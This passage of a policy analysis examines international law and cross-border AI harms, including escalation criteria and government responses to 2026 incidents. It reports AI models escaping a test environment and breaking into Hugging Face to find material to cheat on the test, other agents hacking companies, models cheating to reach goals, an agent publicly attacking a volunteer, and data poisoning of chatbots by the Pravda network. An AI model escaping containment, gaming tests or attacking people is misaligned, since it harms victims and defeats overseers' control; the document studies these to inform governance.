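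If a faulty trading system in one country caused share prices to collapse in another, the articles wouldn't apply. The loss would be easy to express in money, but it would have no physical cause. The Commission meant to exclude harm from government policy, but its wording also excludes harm from faulty software.

Mass deception resembles the Trail smelter case even less. If AI-generated videos persuade people abroad to refuse a vaccine, some may die of a preventable disease. That harm is physical, but it depends on what people believed and decided. If the videos change votes instead, they may cause no physical harm, and their effect may be impossible to measure.

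### Arguments for a wider duty

Coco and Dias argue in *'Handle with Care'* (2024) that customary law is broader than the 2001 articles and already applies to AI. They trace the no-harm rule to disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, long before the environment became a global concern. They also cite examples of non-physical harm, such as anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. Both examples stem from a physical danger, so they are weak support for applying the rule to deception. A 1936 treaty on broadcasting is more relevant to deception, since its members promised to prevent false statements likely to harm international understanding. But it binds only its members, and states may have written it because they thought customary law did not cover propaganda.

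Coco and Dias treat the Corfu Channel principle as a separate duty.

| | Corfu Channel principle | No-harm rule |
|---|---|---|
| **What it covers** | Acts contrary to another state's rights | Significant harm, even from lawful activities |
| **What the source state must know** | It knew, or should have known, about the act | An objective risk is enough, even if the state overlooked it |
| **AI example** | A foreign campaign to disrupt an election | A faulty system that damages a grid abroad |

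The Corfu Channel principle is the better argument against mass deception because it does not require physical effects. The victim state would still have to show that the deception violated one of its rights, and many lies do not violate any.

*Duties Owed* (Walton, 2017) argues that states should be liable for serious cross-border harm even if they broke no other rule. Its main example is the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which destroyed about 3,000 computers and which the United States blamed on North Korea. Walton's definition of harm includes intangible economic damage and requires a close causal link, but not a physical one, so it could cover the market collapse. But states have been reluctant to accept this kind of liability. According to Pemmaraju, an early proposal to make states strictly liable met the objection that the activities were lawful, and later drafts put that liability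 on the operator instead.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues from human rights that states must regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. It combines the right to life with the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious and irreversible harm. Because states must also protect their own people's right to life, this duty would apply whether or not the harm crossed a border. But the paper acknowledges that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle. Its argument would also do little for the victims of a market crash.

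Walton later wrote *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) with Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department. The paper treats technology leaders' warnings about AI as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Such warnings could also serve as evidence, because a government can hardly call a danger unforeseeable after the heads of its own AI companies have described it in public.

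### Objections

States don't bear the risk of consequences that nobody could have foreseen, but they have a continuing duty to look for risks. New knowledge can make an activity legally hazardous when it wasn't before. Coco and Dias argue that governments should already know that AI may fail in situations it was not trained for. This argument seems too broad, because almost every AI system may fail in this way, and the Commission deliberately avoided placing duties on virtually every activity. Evidence that a particular model can break into power grids would make a much stronger case for a duty.

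Private companies build most AI, but this is a weaker objection, since private shipyards built the *Alabama*. It is harder to say which state must control those companies when a model's developer, data centre and customers are in different countries. The Commission gives priority to the state where the activity takes place, and if several states have jurisdiction, each must comply. After Bhopal, developing countries worried about having to answer for risks that a foreign multinational controlled and that they had no means of assessing. A small country that hosts an American company's data centre could have the same worry.

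The victim must also show that the attack came from a government's territory and that the government failed to take reasonable care, but it doesn't have to prove that the government ordered the attack. Even this lower standard can be difficult to meet, and some experts doubted the American evidence against North Korea.

The most serious objection is that states have done little to show they accept such a duty for AI. Customary law depends on what states do and what they believe the law requires. Finland, France and the Netherlands have endorsed due diligence for information technology in general. But each country responded to Grok's sexualised images under its own law, according to Just Security. Another Just Security article says only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents to be developed or deployed on their territory.

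### What the climate opinion adds

The Trail smelter was a single source of pollution, but many AI harms have thousands of sources. The ICJ considered a similar problem in its July 2025 advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (United Nations, 2025). The judges unanimously found that the duty to prevent significant harm applies to greenhouse gases, even though every country emits them. A state's duty includes regulating private companies, according to HSF Kramer's *Defining State obligations in a warming world*.

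Foster (2025) writes that the court also outlined a way to establish causation. The court separated two questions: whether climate change caused a particular event or trend, and how much of the resulting damage is attributable to a particular state or group of states. For AI-enabled fraud, a court could ask how much AI had increased a country's losses and what share came from each source state. The opinion therefore makes a claim about diffuse harm easier to argue, but it doesn't help much with proof, because there is still nothing like emissions data for AI fraud.

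The court also found that states owe their climate duties to the international community as a whole, as Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains. A state can therefore object to a breach even if it isn't specially affected. This reasoning might extend to an AI system that endangered everyone, but probably not to one that damaged one neighbouring country's power grid. The opinion isn't binding, though Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark advisory opinion on States' legal obligations* calls it authoritative and notes that breaching these duties could lead to compensation.

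### Who would pay

The International Law Commission says its principles on compensation have the same scope as its articles on prevention, so they also leave out the market collapse. Tran looks to nuclear power and vaccines for other ways to compensate victims.

Under nuclear liability treaties, victims don't have to prove fault. All claims go to the reactor's operator, normally in the courts of the country where the accident happened. In the Paris Convention's system, the operator's insurance covers at least the first €700 million, its government the next €500 million and the member states together the next €300 million, for a total of at least €1.5 billion. Even smaller AI failures might be too large for such a fund, since the CrowdStrike outage cost America's biggest companies an estimated $5.4 billion.

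A reactor has one obvious operator, but an AI product may have a developer, a cloud provider and a local firm that adapts it. A treaty that sent all claims to the local firm could bankrupt it after a serious accident, while one that sent them to the original developer might make it pay for changes it never saw. Germany and Austria objected to sending all nuclear claims to the operator, partly because other negligent companies could escape liability. A treaty also binds only the states that join it. The Soviet Union belonged to neither of the main nuclear liability treaties when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most leading developers.

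During the COVID-19 pandemic, international schemes compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault, including in countries with weak courts. A similar fund for AI could help patients harmed by the same faulty chatbot in thirty countries, whether or not anything had crossed a border. Tran's main concern is that governments had a clear public reason to support vaccination, whereas public money for AI victims could let companies keep their profits while taxpayers covered the losses. A levy on developers would largely address this concern, although the fund would still have to decide which injuries AI had caused.

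### What a victim state could claim today

If an AI agent running in one country shut down a neighbour's power grid, the neighbour could claim under the no-harm rule that the source state had failed to take reasonable care. It could demand an end to the activity and compensation. It would have to show where the attack came from, that the source state should have foreseen the risk, and that reasonable measures would have reduced it. If the agent caused a market collapse instead, the neighbour would first have to persuade a court that the rule covers purely financial loss. In a case of mass deception, it would probably have to prove that the campaign had violated a specific right, such as freedom from coercive interference in elections.

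The victim state would also need a court with jurisdiction. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states consent, and neither the United States nor China has given general consent in advance. Without that consent, even a good legal argument may achieve little, as the states harmed by Chernobyl found. A victim state may take countermeasures, such as suspending its own obligations to the source state, but these work best for states with bargaining power.

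For physical damage, a new treaty would therefore mainly add a court, a clear duty to warn and an agreed way to pay victims. For financial loss and deception, it would first have to establish that states owe each other a duty. Common-mode harm is harder to fit into the existing rules. If a hospital downloads a foreign model and runs it on its own computers, the activity that harms its patients takes place in the hospital's own country, so the no-harm rule probably gives that country's government no claim. The government might have a claim if the same model gave the same advice from a data centre abroad.

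## Which AI failures cross borders by nature

Whether a victim state has a legal claim depends partly on where the software ran. Whether governments need new international rules for an AI failure depends on three other questions:

- Can the state where the harm lands stop it alone?
- Does the source state suffer enough to act unprompted?
- Can anyone trace the harm to its source?

A state that can protect itself may want information from other governments, but it doesn't need their promises. A treaty adds most when the victim can't stop the harm and the source state has too little reason to stop it. The kind of agreement that is possible also depends on how well states can trace harm to its source. European states agreed on equal cuts in sulphur with only rough data on who was harming whom, but they needed much better data to give each country its own limit.

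### Market contagion

If many financial firms use similar AI models to trade, one piece of bad news may lead them all to sell at once. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the problem of traders using a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

Borrowing can spread these sales to other countries. Suppose a fund owns £50 million of British government bonds and £50 million of German ones. It paid for them with £10 million of its own money and £90 million of loans, and its lenders let it hold bonds worth at most ten times its own money. If British bonds fall by 4%, the fund loses £2 million. It then has £8 million of its own, so it can hold only £80 million of bonds and must sell £18 million of the £98 million it has left. If it sells equal amounts of each, it sells £9 million of German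 bonds even though nothing has changed in Germany. If models had led twenty such funds to buy the same bonds, the funds would sell £180 million of German bonds in total, which could lower the price and force them to sell more.

Financial authorities have described parts of this process. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in 2025 that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to hold similar positions and act alike under stress, which could make it harder for businesses to borrow. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* covers the forced sales, but in bond markets generally rather than in connection with AI. It describes a small number of hedge funds that borrow heavily and pursue similar strategies in several countries, and warns that a disorderly rush to sell could spill across borders. By November, the committee was also examining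 AI agents that respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

These are warnings, but ordinary trading algorithms have already caused something similar. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the American "flash crash" of 2010, when one large sell order set off similar algorithms and briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value within fifteen minutes. Exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices move too far.

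A country can halt trading on its own exchanges, but it can't stop its banks from losing money on what they own abroad. The country where a crash starts has a strong reason to prevent it, because its own savers would be hurt, but it may ignore losses elsewhere. The cause of a crash is hard to trace because trading records don't show why so many models sold, and experts still argue about what caused the 2010 crash. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board listed market correlations among the AI risks that are particularly hard to monitor (Insurance Journal, *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up*, 2025). The Bank of England is now testing how AI might cause herding and is working with foreign counterparts to study trading agents (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

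### Agents that act abroad

An AI agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* explains that some agents can write and run code, and can operate other programs by sending them instructions through application programming interfaces (APIs).

Suppose a user in Canada asks an agent to tidy up a company's files and gives it an access token, a string of characters that proves it has permission. The agent's model, which runs in an American data centre, mistakenly sends a storage service in Ireland an instruction to delete a folder. The service checks the token and deletes the folder. It cannot check whether a person approved the deletion, and it will usually accept a valid token from any country. If the folder held a German hospital's records, the mistake in America has harmed patients in Germany within seconds.

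Criminals could use stolen tokens to cause cross-border harm on purpose. In January 2026, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. It held about 1.5 million tokens, and some of the agents' accounts had permission to handle money. The researchers reported the problem and it was fixed within hours, but a thief in any country could have used the tokens first. Agents can also infect each other. Gomez and colleagues cite research in which a single doctored image could compromise up to a million agents as each one passed it on to others.

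The victim state can require its hospitals and banks to improve their security, but it can't shut down an agent running abroad. The source state may not suffer if the agent's targets are in other countries. Finding the source can also be hard. In February 2026, after a volunteer rejected an agent's contribution to a software project, the agent researched the volunteer and publicly attacked them. According to Gomez and colleagues, nobody has identified the agent's operator or the model it used. Police can use the Budapest Convention if a criminal directs an agent, but there may be nobody to charge if the agent acts on its own.

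### Global assistants

Harm from a chatbot's answer usually falls on the user, so it is mostly common-mode, but it can still be widespread. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models for signs that they might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Gomez and colleagues report potential for severe distortion in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations and for mild distortion in about one in 50 to 70. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

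Each country can regulate or block an assistant, though doing so has drawbacks. The source state usually has many users to protect, but it has less reason to act on faults that appear only in foreign languages; Facebook similarly neglected Burmese. The product is easy to identify, but it is hard to show that it caused a particular person's breakdown. OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking but does not break the estimate down by country, and most of the documented deaths and hospital stays are in American reports. The evidence on Grok's sexualised images is better because authorities in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations.

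A foreign government can also exploit the worldwide use of the same assistants. The Pravda network, which Gomez and colleagues link to Russian military intelligence, publishes about 3.6 million articles a year on more than 280 websites, partly so that AI companies will train their models on them. An audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. This harm spills over from Russia through a common-mode fault. A country could block the websites, but that wouldn't remove the claims from models that had already learned them.

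### Openly released weights

Once anyone can download a model's weights, the developer cannot recall it as a manufacturer would recall a faulty car or drug. A carmaker knows roughly who bought its cars, and the authorities can keep any unreturned ones off the road. A recalled drug eventually runs out. But users can copy a model's weights perfectly, run the model without contacting the developer, and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

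Suppose 100,000 people download a dangerous model and 99% of them delete it when the developer asks. The remaining 1,000 copies still work, and any of their owners can put the model back online. People who want it for something harmful are the most likely to keep it.

Gomez and colleagues divide recovery from an AI incident into four stages: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and repairing the damage to society. They treat an incident as fully irreversible if nobody can regain control, because the later stages depend on it. By that standard, publishing a dangerous model's weights is irreversible from the first day, even if nobody misuses the model for years.

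A victim state can ban a dangerous open model at home but can't stop criminals elsewhere from using it. The source state faces the same danger, but it may also want its companies' models to spread around the world. The developer has no records of private use, and a retrained copy may be hard to recognise. But most open models aren't dangerous in this way, and states that only use AI benefit from openness. They can test an open model themselves, and another government can't cut off the copies they already have, whereas Washington temporarily cut off access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026.

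### Failures that stay at home

On 5 November 2026, three driverless cars run by the American company Waymo entered a construction zone on a closed stretch of freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called this an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Waymo says the construction-zone incident caused no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The company must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it can resume freeway service.

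California could ban Waymo from its freeways without anyone else's help. The order had no force outside the state, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Fixing the cars was harder than stopping them. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of problems with construction zones, and in June it told federal regulators about more than a dozen such incidents.

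Australia's "Robodebt" benefits scheme, which used a simple formula rather than modern AI, is an example of domestically contained harm. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used it to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while claiming benefits, by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including the months when they correctly reported earning nothing. The government sent hundreds of thousands of people demands for money they often didn't owe. The victims, the agency and the courts that could stop it were all Australian. Even so, Australia was slow to act, because the officials who ran the scheme weren't the people it harmed.

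| Failure | Can the victim state stop it alone? | Will the source state act unprompted? | Can anyone trace it? | Main kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Market contagion** | Only on its own exchanges | Partly, but it may ignore losses abroad | The trades, but often not the cause | Spillover |
| **Agents acting abroad** | No, though it can improve its defences | Often not | Sometimes | Spillover |
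| **Global assistants** | Mostly | Usually, if its own people suffer too | To the product, but rarely for each victim | Common-mode |
| **Open weights** | No | Uncertain | Rarely | Spillover, through misuse |
| **Driverless cars and benefits systems** | Yes | It is the same state | Usually | Contained |

Binding promises between states would add the most value for agents and open weights. They would be easier to enforce for agents, because a government can order a company to switch off an agent running in its data centres. Promises about open weights are useful only if states keep them before the weights are released.

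### Eight criteria for an international response

Gomez and colleagues address a more immediate problem, which is when one government should alert others to an AI incident. They propose eight criteria, which officials would apply in order:

1. **Cause.** AI must have helped cause the incident. If this is unclear, officials keep the case open while they investigate.
2. **Scope.** Some laws exclude areas such as defence, but this framework is meant to exclude none.
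3. **Immediate triggers.** Three kinds of event call for escalation, meaning an international response, before anyone has confirmed any harm. They are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the theft of a dangerous model's weights, unless someone has confirmed that they are contained; and a system that its developer may be unable to correct or shut down.
4. **Pattern.** Officials assess incidents with the same root cause together if they happen close enough in time. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical fault and 90 for similar behaviour in different models.
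5. **Severity.** Harm that reaches either of the top two levels on a five-level scale calls for escalation.
6. **Cross-border spread.** Confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions is enough.
7. **Irreversible harm.** A contained incident qualifies if its permanent damage has consequences for other countries.
8. **Near misses.** A narrowly avoided disaster leads to a lower-level alert if the same fault could affect other developers or countries.

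The test of cross-border spread also covers harm that officials have confirmed in only one country, if the harm is still growing and could cross a border. Officials escalate such a case if containing the harm requires action abroad or if the damage is irreversible. Otherwise, they send an alert.

The immediate triggers are meant to close a gap in existing law. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI, counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer may know about the theft within hours but never learn what the thieves did with the model. Gomez and colleagues therefore want escalation when there is little time to act, severe harm is likely and nobody can see the whole chain of events.

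### What the trials revealed

Trials on ten real incidents showed that officials often wouldn't have the information they needed. Developers hold the records of conversations, training data and internal safety tests, and Gomez and colleagues think developers are unlikely to share them unless the law requires it. Even a cooperative developer can't see whether a rival's model has the same fault. In the Moltbook case, the platform's operator held the relevant data, so a duty that applied only to model developers would not have covered it.

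Pooling every company's records wouldn't be enough either. The Russian influence campaigns produced no signal in developers' systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered them. Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news, so they probably undercount harm in other countries. Gomez and Machado recommend first working out who can see what at each stage of an incident (*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*).

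The trials also exposed problems with the criteria. The severity scale is designed for tangible damage, so neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm to chatbot users clearly reached the required level. The paper is inconsistent about Grok. In one passage the case qualifies because the images, taken together, meet the severity test, but in another it qualifies only because it crossed borders. The paper also says that no field is out of scope, yet a case about Israel's use of AI to select military targets failed the trial because it was military. Because of these problems, two governments could apply the same criteria to the same incident and reach different answers.

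### Where the criteria and the three questions disagree

The severity criterion and the three questions differ most clearly on severe harm inside one country. If a benefits system drove many people to suicide, the severity criterion would require an international response even if every victim lived in the country that built it. Under the three questions, the harm would count as one that country could stop alone. Gomez and colleagues seem to accept the second view elsewhere in the paper, where they call a severe incident that one jurisdiction can handle "a domestic matter".

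The criteria also treat common-mode harm as more international than the three questions do. A faulty medical chatbot that hurt patients in two countries would qualify immediately, even though each country could ban it. Waymo's freeway incidents hurt nobody, but they could reasonably lead to an alert because a car that enters a construction zone might kill a worker, and other companies' cars might have the same weakness.

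Much of this disagreement disappears once warnings and treaties are considered separately. Warning other governments takes little effort and can be useful even if each can deal with the problem alone, so the threshold for it should be low. A treaty takes years to negotiate and limits what states may do, so it needs a stronger justification. A severe failure contained within one country could still justify a warning if other countries use similar systems. If they don't, it is hard to see what an international response would achieve.

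The criteria are arguably too narrow on open weights. Theft of a dangerous model is an immediate trigger, but a developer publishing the same model isn't, even though both give strangers copies that nobody can recall. The test of cross-border spread mentions open release, but it covers harm that has already begun to spread. Helping someone build a weapon would be a separate trigger, but by then the model's weights would already be public.

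Market contagion is different because a flash crash like the one in 2010 would be over before officials had worked through the first criterion. They would need automatic limits on trading agreed in advance, and the criteria would mainly help them decide whom to involve afterwards.

### How deployment changes the answer

Whether an AI failure crosses borders can depend as much on where a company sells the product, and what it lets the product do, as on the fault itself. Waymo planned to start driverless service in London in September 2026 but still had no permit by the middle of the month (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*). It plans to open in Munich in 2027 and has set up subsidiaries in several European countries (Holt, 2026, *Waymo is expanding to Germany, with service in Munich planned for 2027*). If its cars have the same trouble with construction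 zones in Europe, a contained failure will have become a common-mode one. British and German regulators could still keep the cars off their own roads, but they would want to see California's evidence first.

Giving an AI product more power can turn common-mode harm into spillover. A bank's chatbot that only explains loans can mislead the customer using it. If the bank also lets it make payments, the same misunderstanding could send a company's money abroad or leave a foreign supplier unpaid. Wider use can also spread harm across borders. A flawed trading model may ruin one fund, but if rival funds in five countries adopt it, they may all be forced to sell at the same time.

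Companies and governments can also make choices that keep failures within one country. A bank can require a person to approve foreign payments, and a regulator can limit how much a fund borrows. Most choices that affect how far a failure spreads are easy to reverse. Waymo could leave Munich, for example, and the bank could remove its chatbot's access to accounts. But a developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back.

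## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

In January 2026, people around the world used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others, which was mainly a common-mode harm. In July, AI models from three American companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The best-documented break-in was largely contained in the United States, but it could just as easily have hit a foreign company. Governments dealt with Grok mostly under their own laws, while the July incidents prompted an international appeal. No treaty has followed either episode so far.

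### Grok in January

Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok, which people can use on his social network, X. From late December 2025, users asked Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. The table lists some of the main government responses.

| Date in 2026 | Where | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India | The government ordered X to remove unlawful images and report back within 72 hours |
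| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocked Grok until 1 February |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Blocked Grok until 23 January |
| 12 January | Britain | Ofcom began an investigation, and ministers promised to bring a ban on creating such images into force |
| 13 January | United States | The Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue |
| 14 January | California | The attorney general began an investigation |
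| Mid-January | Philippines | Blocked Grok for about a week |
| 26 January | EU | The Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act |

These governments acted within weeks of each other, but separately. The closest thing to a joint response came in February, when about 60 privacy regulators issued a statement on AI-generated images of real people. It restated companies' existing duties and created no new ones.

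Much of the law also predated the scandal. Britain's Parliament had passed the ban on creating such images in 2025, and the US Senate had approved an earlier version of its bill in 2024. As with the CrowdStrike outage, it's easier to show that governments acted faster because of the episode than that they got new ideas from it.

On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, wherever the user was. X also said it would block some other images only where they were illegal, so countries without such laws got less protection even though their people used the same product.

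Blocking Grok in Malaysia could not stop people abroad from making sexualised images of Malaysian women, but governments still relied on their own laws.

### The July break-ins

On 16 July the AI company Hugging Face announced that it had been hit by an unusually automated cyberattack. It had already gone to the police but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own models, which had got out of a test environment and were looking for material to help them cheat on the test. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the immediate damage was limited, and that observers called it the first real case of an AI company losing control of its models in this way.

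Anthropic and Meta soon revealed that their agents had hacked companies too, after being mistakenly given internet access during tests, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*.

The OpenAI case was mostly domestic. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that the model ran on American chips in an American data centre for an American company. Hugging Face is based in New York, although it has staff in Paris and serves developers worldwide. But the border did not protect companies in other countries. The models targeted Hugging Face because they inferred it might have useful material, and a company in Oslo with the same material would have been just as likely a target.

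American law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about the incident. California and New York make large AI companies report critical safety incidents, but according to Booth, only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, says the version the legislature passed would have covered the incident, and blames lobbying by OpenAI and others for the later change. The federal government had recently introduced a voluntary period for checking new models before release, but Chatham House notes that the break-in happened before that period would have begun.

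The first remedies came from the companies. OpenAI promised better-isolated test environments. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that automatically blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. Meta said it was still investigating.

### The Nordic call for control

The clearest international response came two months later. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland, with those of 18 other countries and the European Commission, issued the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wrote that they had recently seen AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". This is almost certainly a reference to the July break-ins, though they named no company. They made three demands:

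1. Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should build on existing arrangements and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability.

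The first demand would not have been enough to prevent the July incidents, because they happened during testing. Companies would also need rules on how to run such tests safely. The second demand fits those incidents better, since a developer that learns how a rival's model escaped can check its own test environments.

In their third demand, the leaders who signed the call asked states to meet when AI systems became capable of something dangerous, whether or not they had harmed anyone abroad. Under the nuclear convention of 1986, by contrast, the duty to warn depends on radiation crossing a border or being likely to. A contained incident had persuaded governments elsewhere to ask for an international body, much as Three Mile Island led the Netherlands and Sweden, among others, to ask for a convention. But the call is only a request, and the 1986 negotiators considered and rejected a duty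 that didn't depend on a border.

The signatories included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. By the next day 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not. Most of the signatories have no leading AI developer, so Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory would class them as pushers, though it doesn't explain why Japan and India stayed out. The signatories also insisted that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI, a common concern among countries without big developers.

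### What Washington wanted

Three weeks earlier, the US government had said it would ask the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new institutions for governing AI, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). Canada planned to argue for more attention to safety and public trust. The G20 can't compel anyone, but national regulators often refer to its language.

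Washington seems to have largely got its way. *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026), from the newsletter Moveable Feed, reports that G20 representatives approved guidelines on "flexible" governance in early September, with China's support. If so, the United States and China, the two main source states, had both endorsed a light approach within seven weeks of OpenAI's disclosure.

On 29 September the heads of companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House pledge to keep their AI in check. The pledge has no legal force, whereas the same companies can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking EU rules, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). It was a promise by companies to their own government, so it isn't an international rule, even a soft one. The July incidents may have contributed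 to it, but the timing is weak evidence because company heads were already asking for action by then. The International Bar Association reports that in September OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would welcome safety requirements and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said development needed to slow down.

That month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Of all these measures, it comes closest to treating AI accidents as a problem between states.

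### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain did not sign the Nordic call, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, was already planning a global AI agreement. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 22 September that he wanted to pursue it through Britain's 2027 G20 presidency and was presenting the country as an honest broker.

Burnham gave the details on 30 November in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which proposes a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. First, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, the public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it. EconoTimes'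 *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) stresses that other governments have yet to accept the proposal.

Burnham's announcement focuses on the possibility that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and does not mention the July break-ins. Burnham had just received a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warning that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by the MP who questioned Burnham about it, quotes the letter as calling the eventual extent of this "highly uncertain". The case for the compact therefore rests on a harm that governments expect, though nobody can yet say where it would occur.

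The announcement cites one actual incident, a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, although the investigation was continuing. The measures Burnham linked to the attack were domestic, including a review of every department's cyber defences and a commitment to consider whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should cover government services. If the attackers were abroad, this was a spillover, and Britain's first response was to improve its own protection, much as Barrett expected of countries facing bioterrorism.

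Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) concludes that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the United States and China on board. In July the think tank had argued that Britain's advantage was the AISI's technical reputation. The institute had just found that every model it tested, wherever it came from, would sometimes cheat to reach a goal. Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries, and the institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami this month.

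The compact may be easier for Washington to accept than the Nordic call, since none of the four guardrails requires a new international institution. But the two countries that matter most could sign it without changing much, because "quick to report incidents" doesn't specify what counts as an incident or who should be told.

### What was already under way

Governments and international bodies had begun several of the year's initiatives before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

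| Initiative | When it began | Link to the July incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe's AI convention | Opened for signature in September 2024 | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First met on 6–7 July 2026, under a 2024 mandate | None |
| China's World AI Cooperation Organization | Xi Jinping promoted it on 17 July 2026 | None |
| Nordic call | 21 September 2026 | Alludes to them |
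| Manchester Compact | Planned by September 2026, set out on 30 November | Not mentioned in the announcement |

Governments were already discussing a range of AI harms at the UN meeting, before the break-ins. A UN scientific panel had warned in June that AI could cause catastrophic harm, with or without malicious users. At the meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to adopt a child safety pledge, under which no company would let its AI generate sexual images of children. The pledge would address part of what went wrong with Grok, but Johnson's UN News report, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, does not connect the two.

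British ministers had also been calling for international rules. On 6 July, Yvette Cooper argued that the world should not wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before setting rules, as it had with nuclear weapons, according to The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*. She wanted the United States and China to take part. Burnham's later plan fits this existing policy, so Britain might well have proposed something like the compact even without the July incidents.

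### A treaty without a disaster

No disaster prompted the only binding AI treaty, which the Council of Europe opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The first signatories included the United States, Britain and the EU, according to Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty*. A year later, the European law journal eucrim counted 16 countries and the EU as signatories. Armenia signed in January 2026 and Albania in June, but the dates alone don't show that Grok influenced either decision.

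The treaty takes effect three months after five parties have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of ministers in Moldova. The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The Dutch Treaty Database's list, which is recent enough to include Albania's June signature, gives no date of entry into force for the EU and shows that Canada, Iceland and Japan had signed but not ratified. The treaty was therefore still not in force twenty-one months after it opened for signature, whereas the nuclear notification convention needed only three states' consent and took effect a month after its adoption.

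The AI convention would also have been of limited use in July. It generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A break-in that exposed people's private data might fall under that exception, but one that took only exam answers probably wouldn't. Grok's images are much closer to the treaty's purpose, but each member may choose how to deal with risks from private companies, so the treaty would not have guaranteed the same protection everywhere.

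### How the record fits the three views

The spillover view correctly predicts that neither episode would quickly lead to a treaty. This is weak evidence for it, because treaties are rare and the damage was small compared with Chernobyl's. The view is better at predicting who asked for rules. Governments that could be the next victims called for an international body, while the main source states preferred voluntary promises. The model also allows for a contained incident to change what other countries expect, which plausibly explains the Nordic call.

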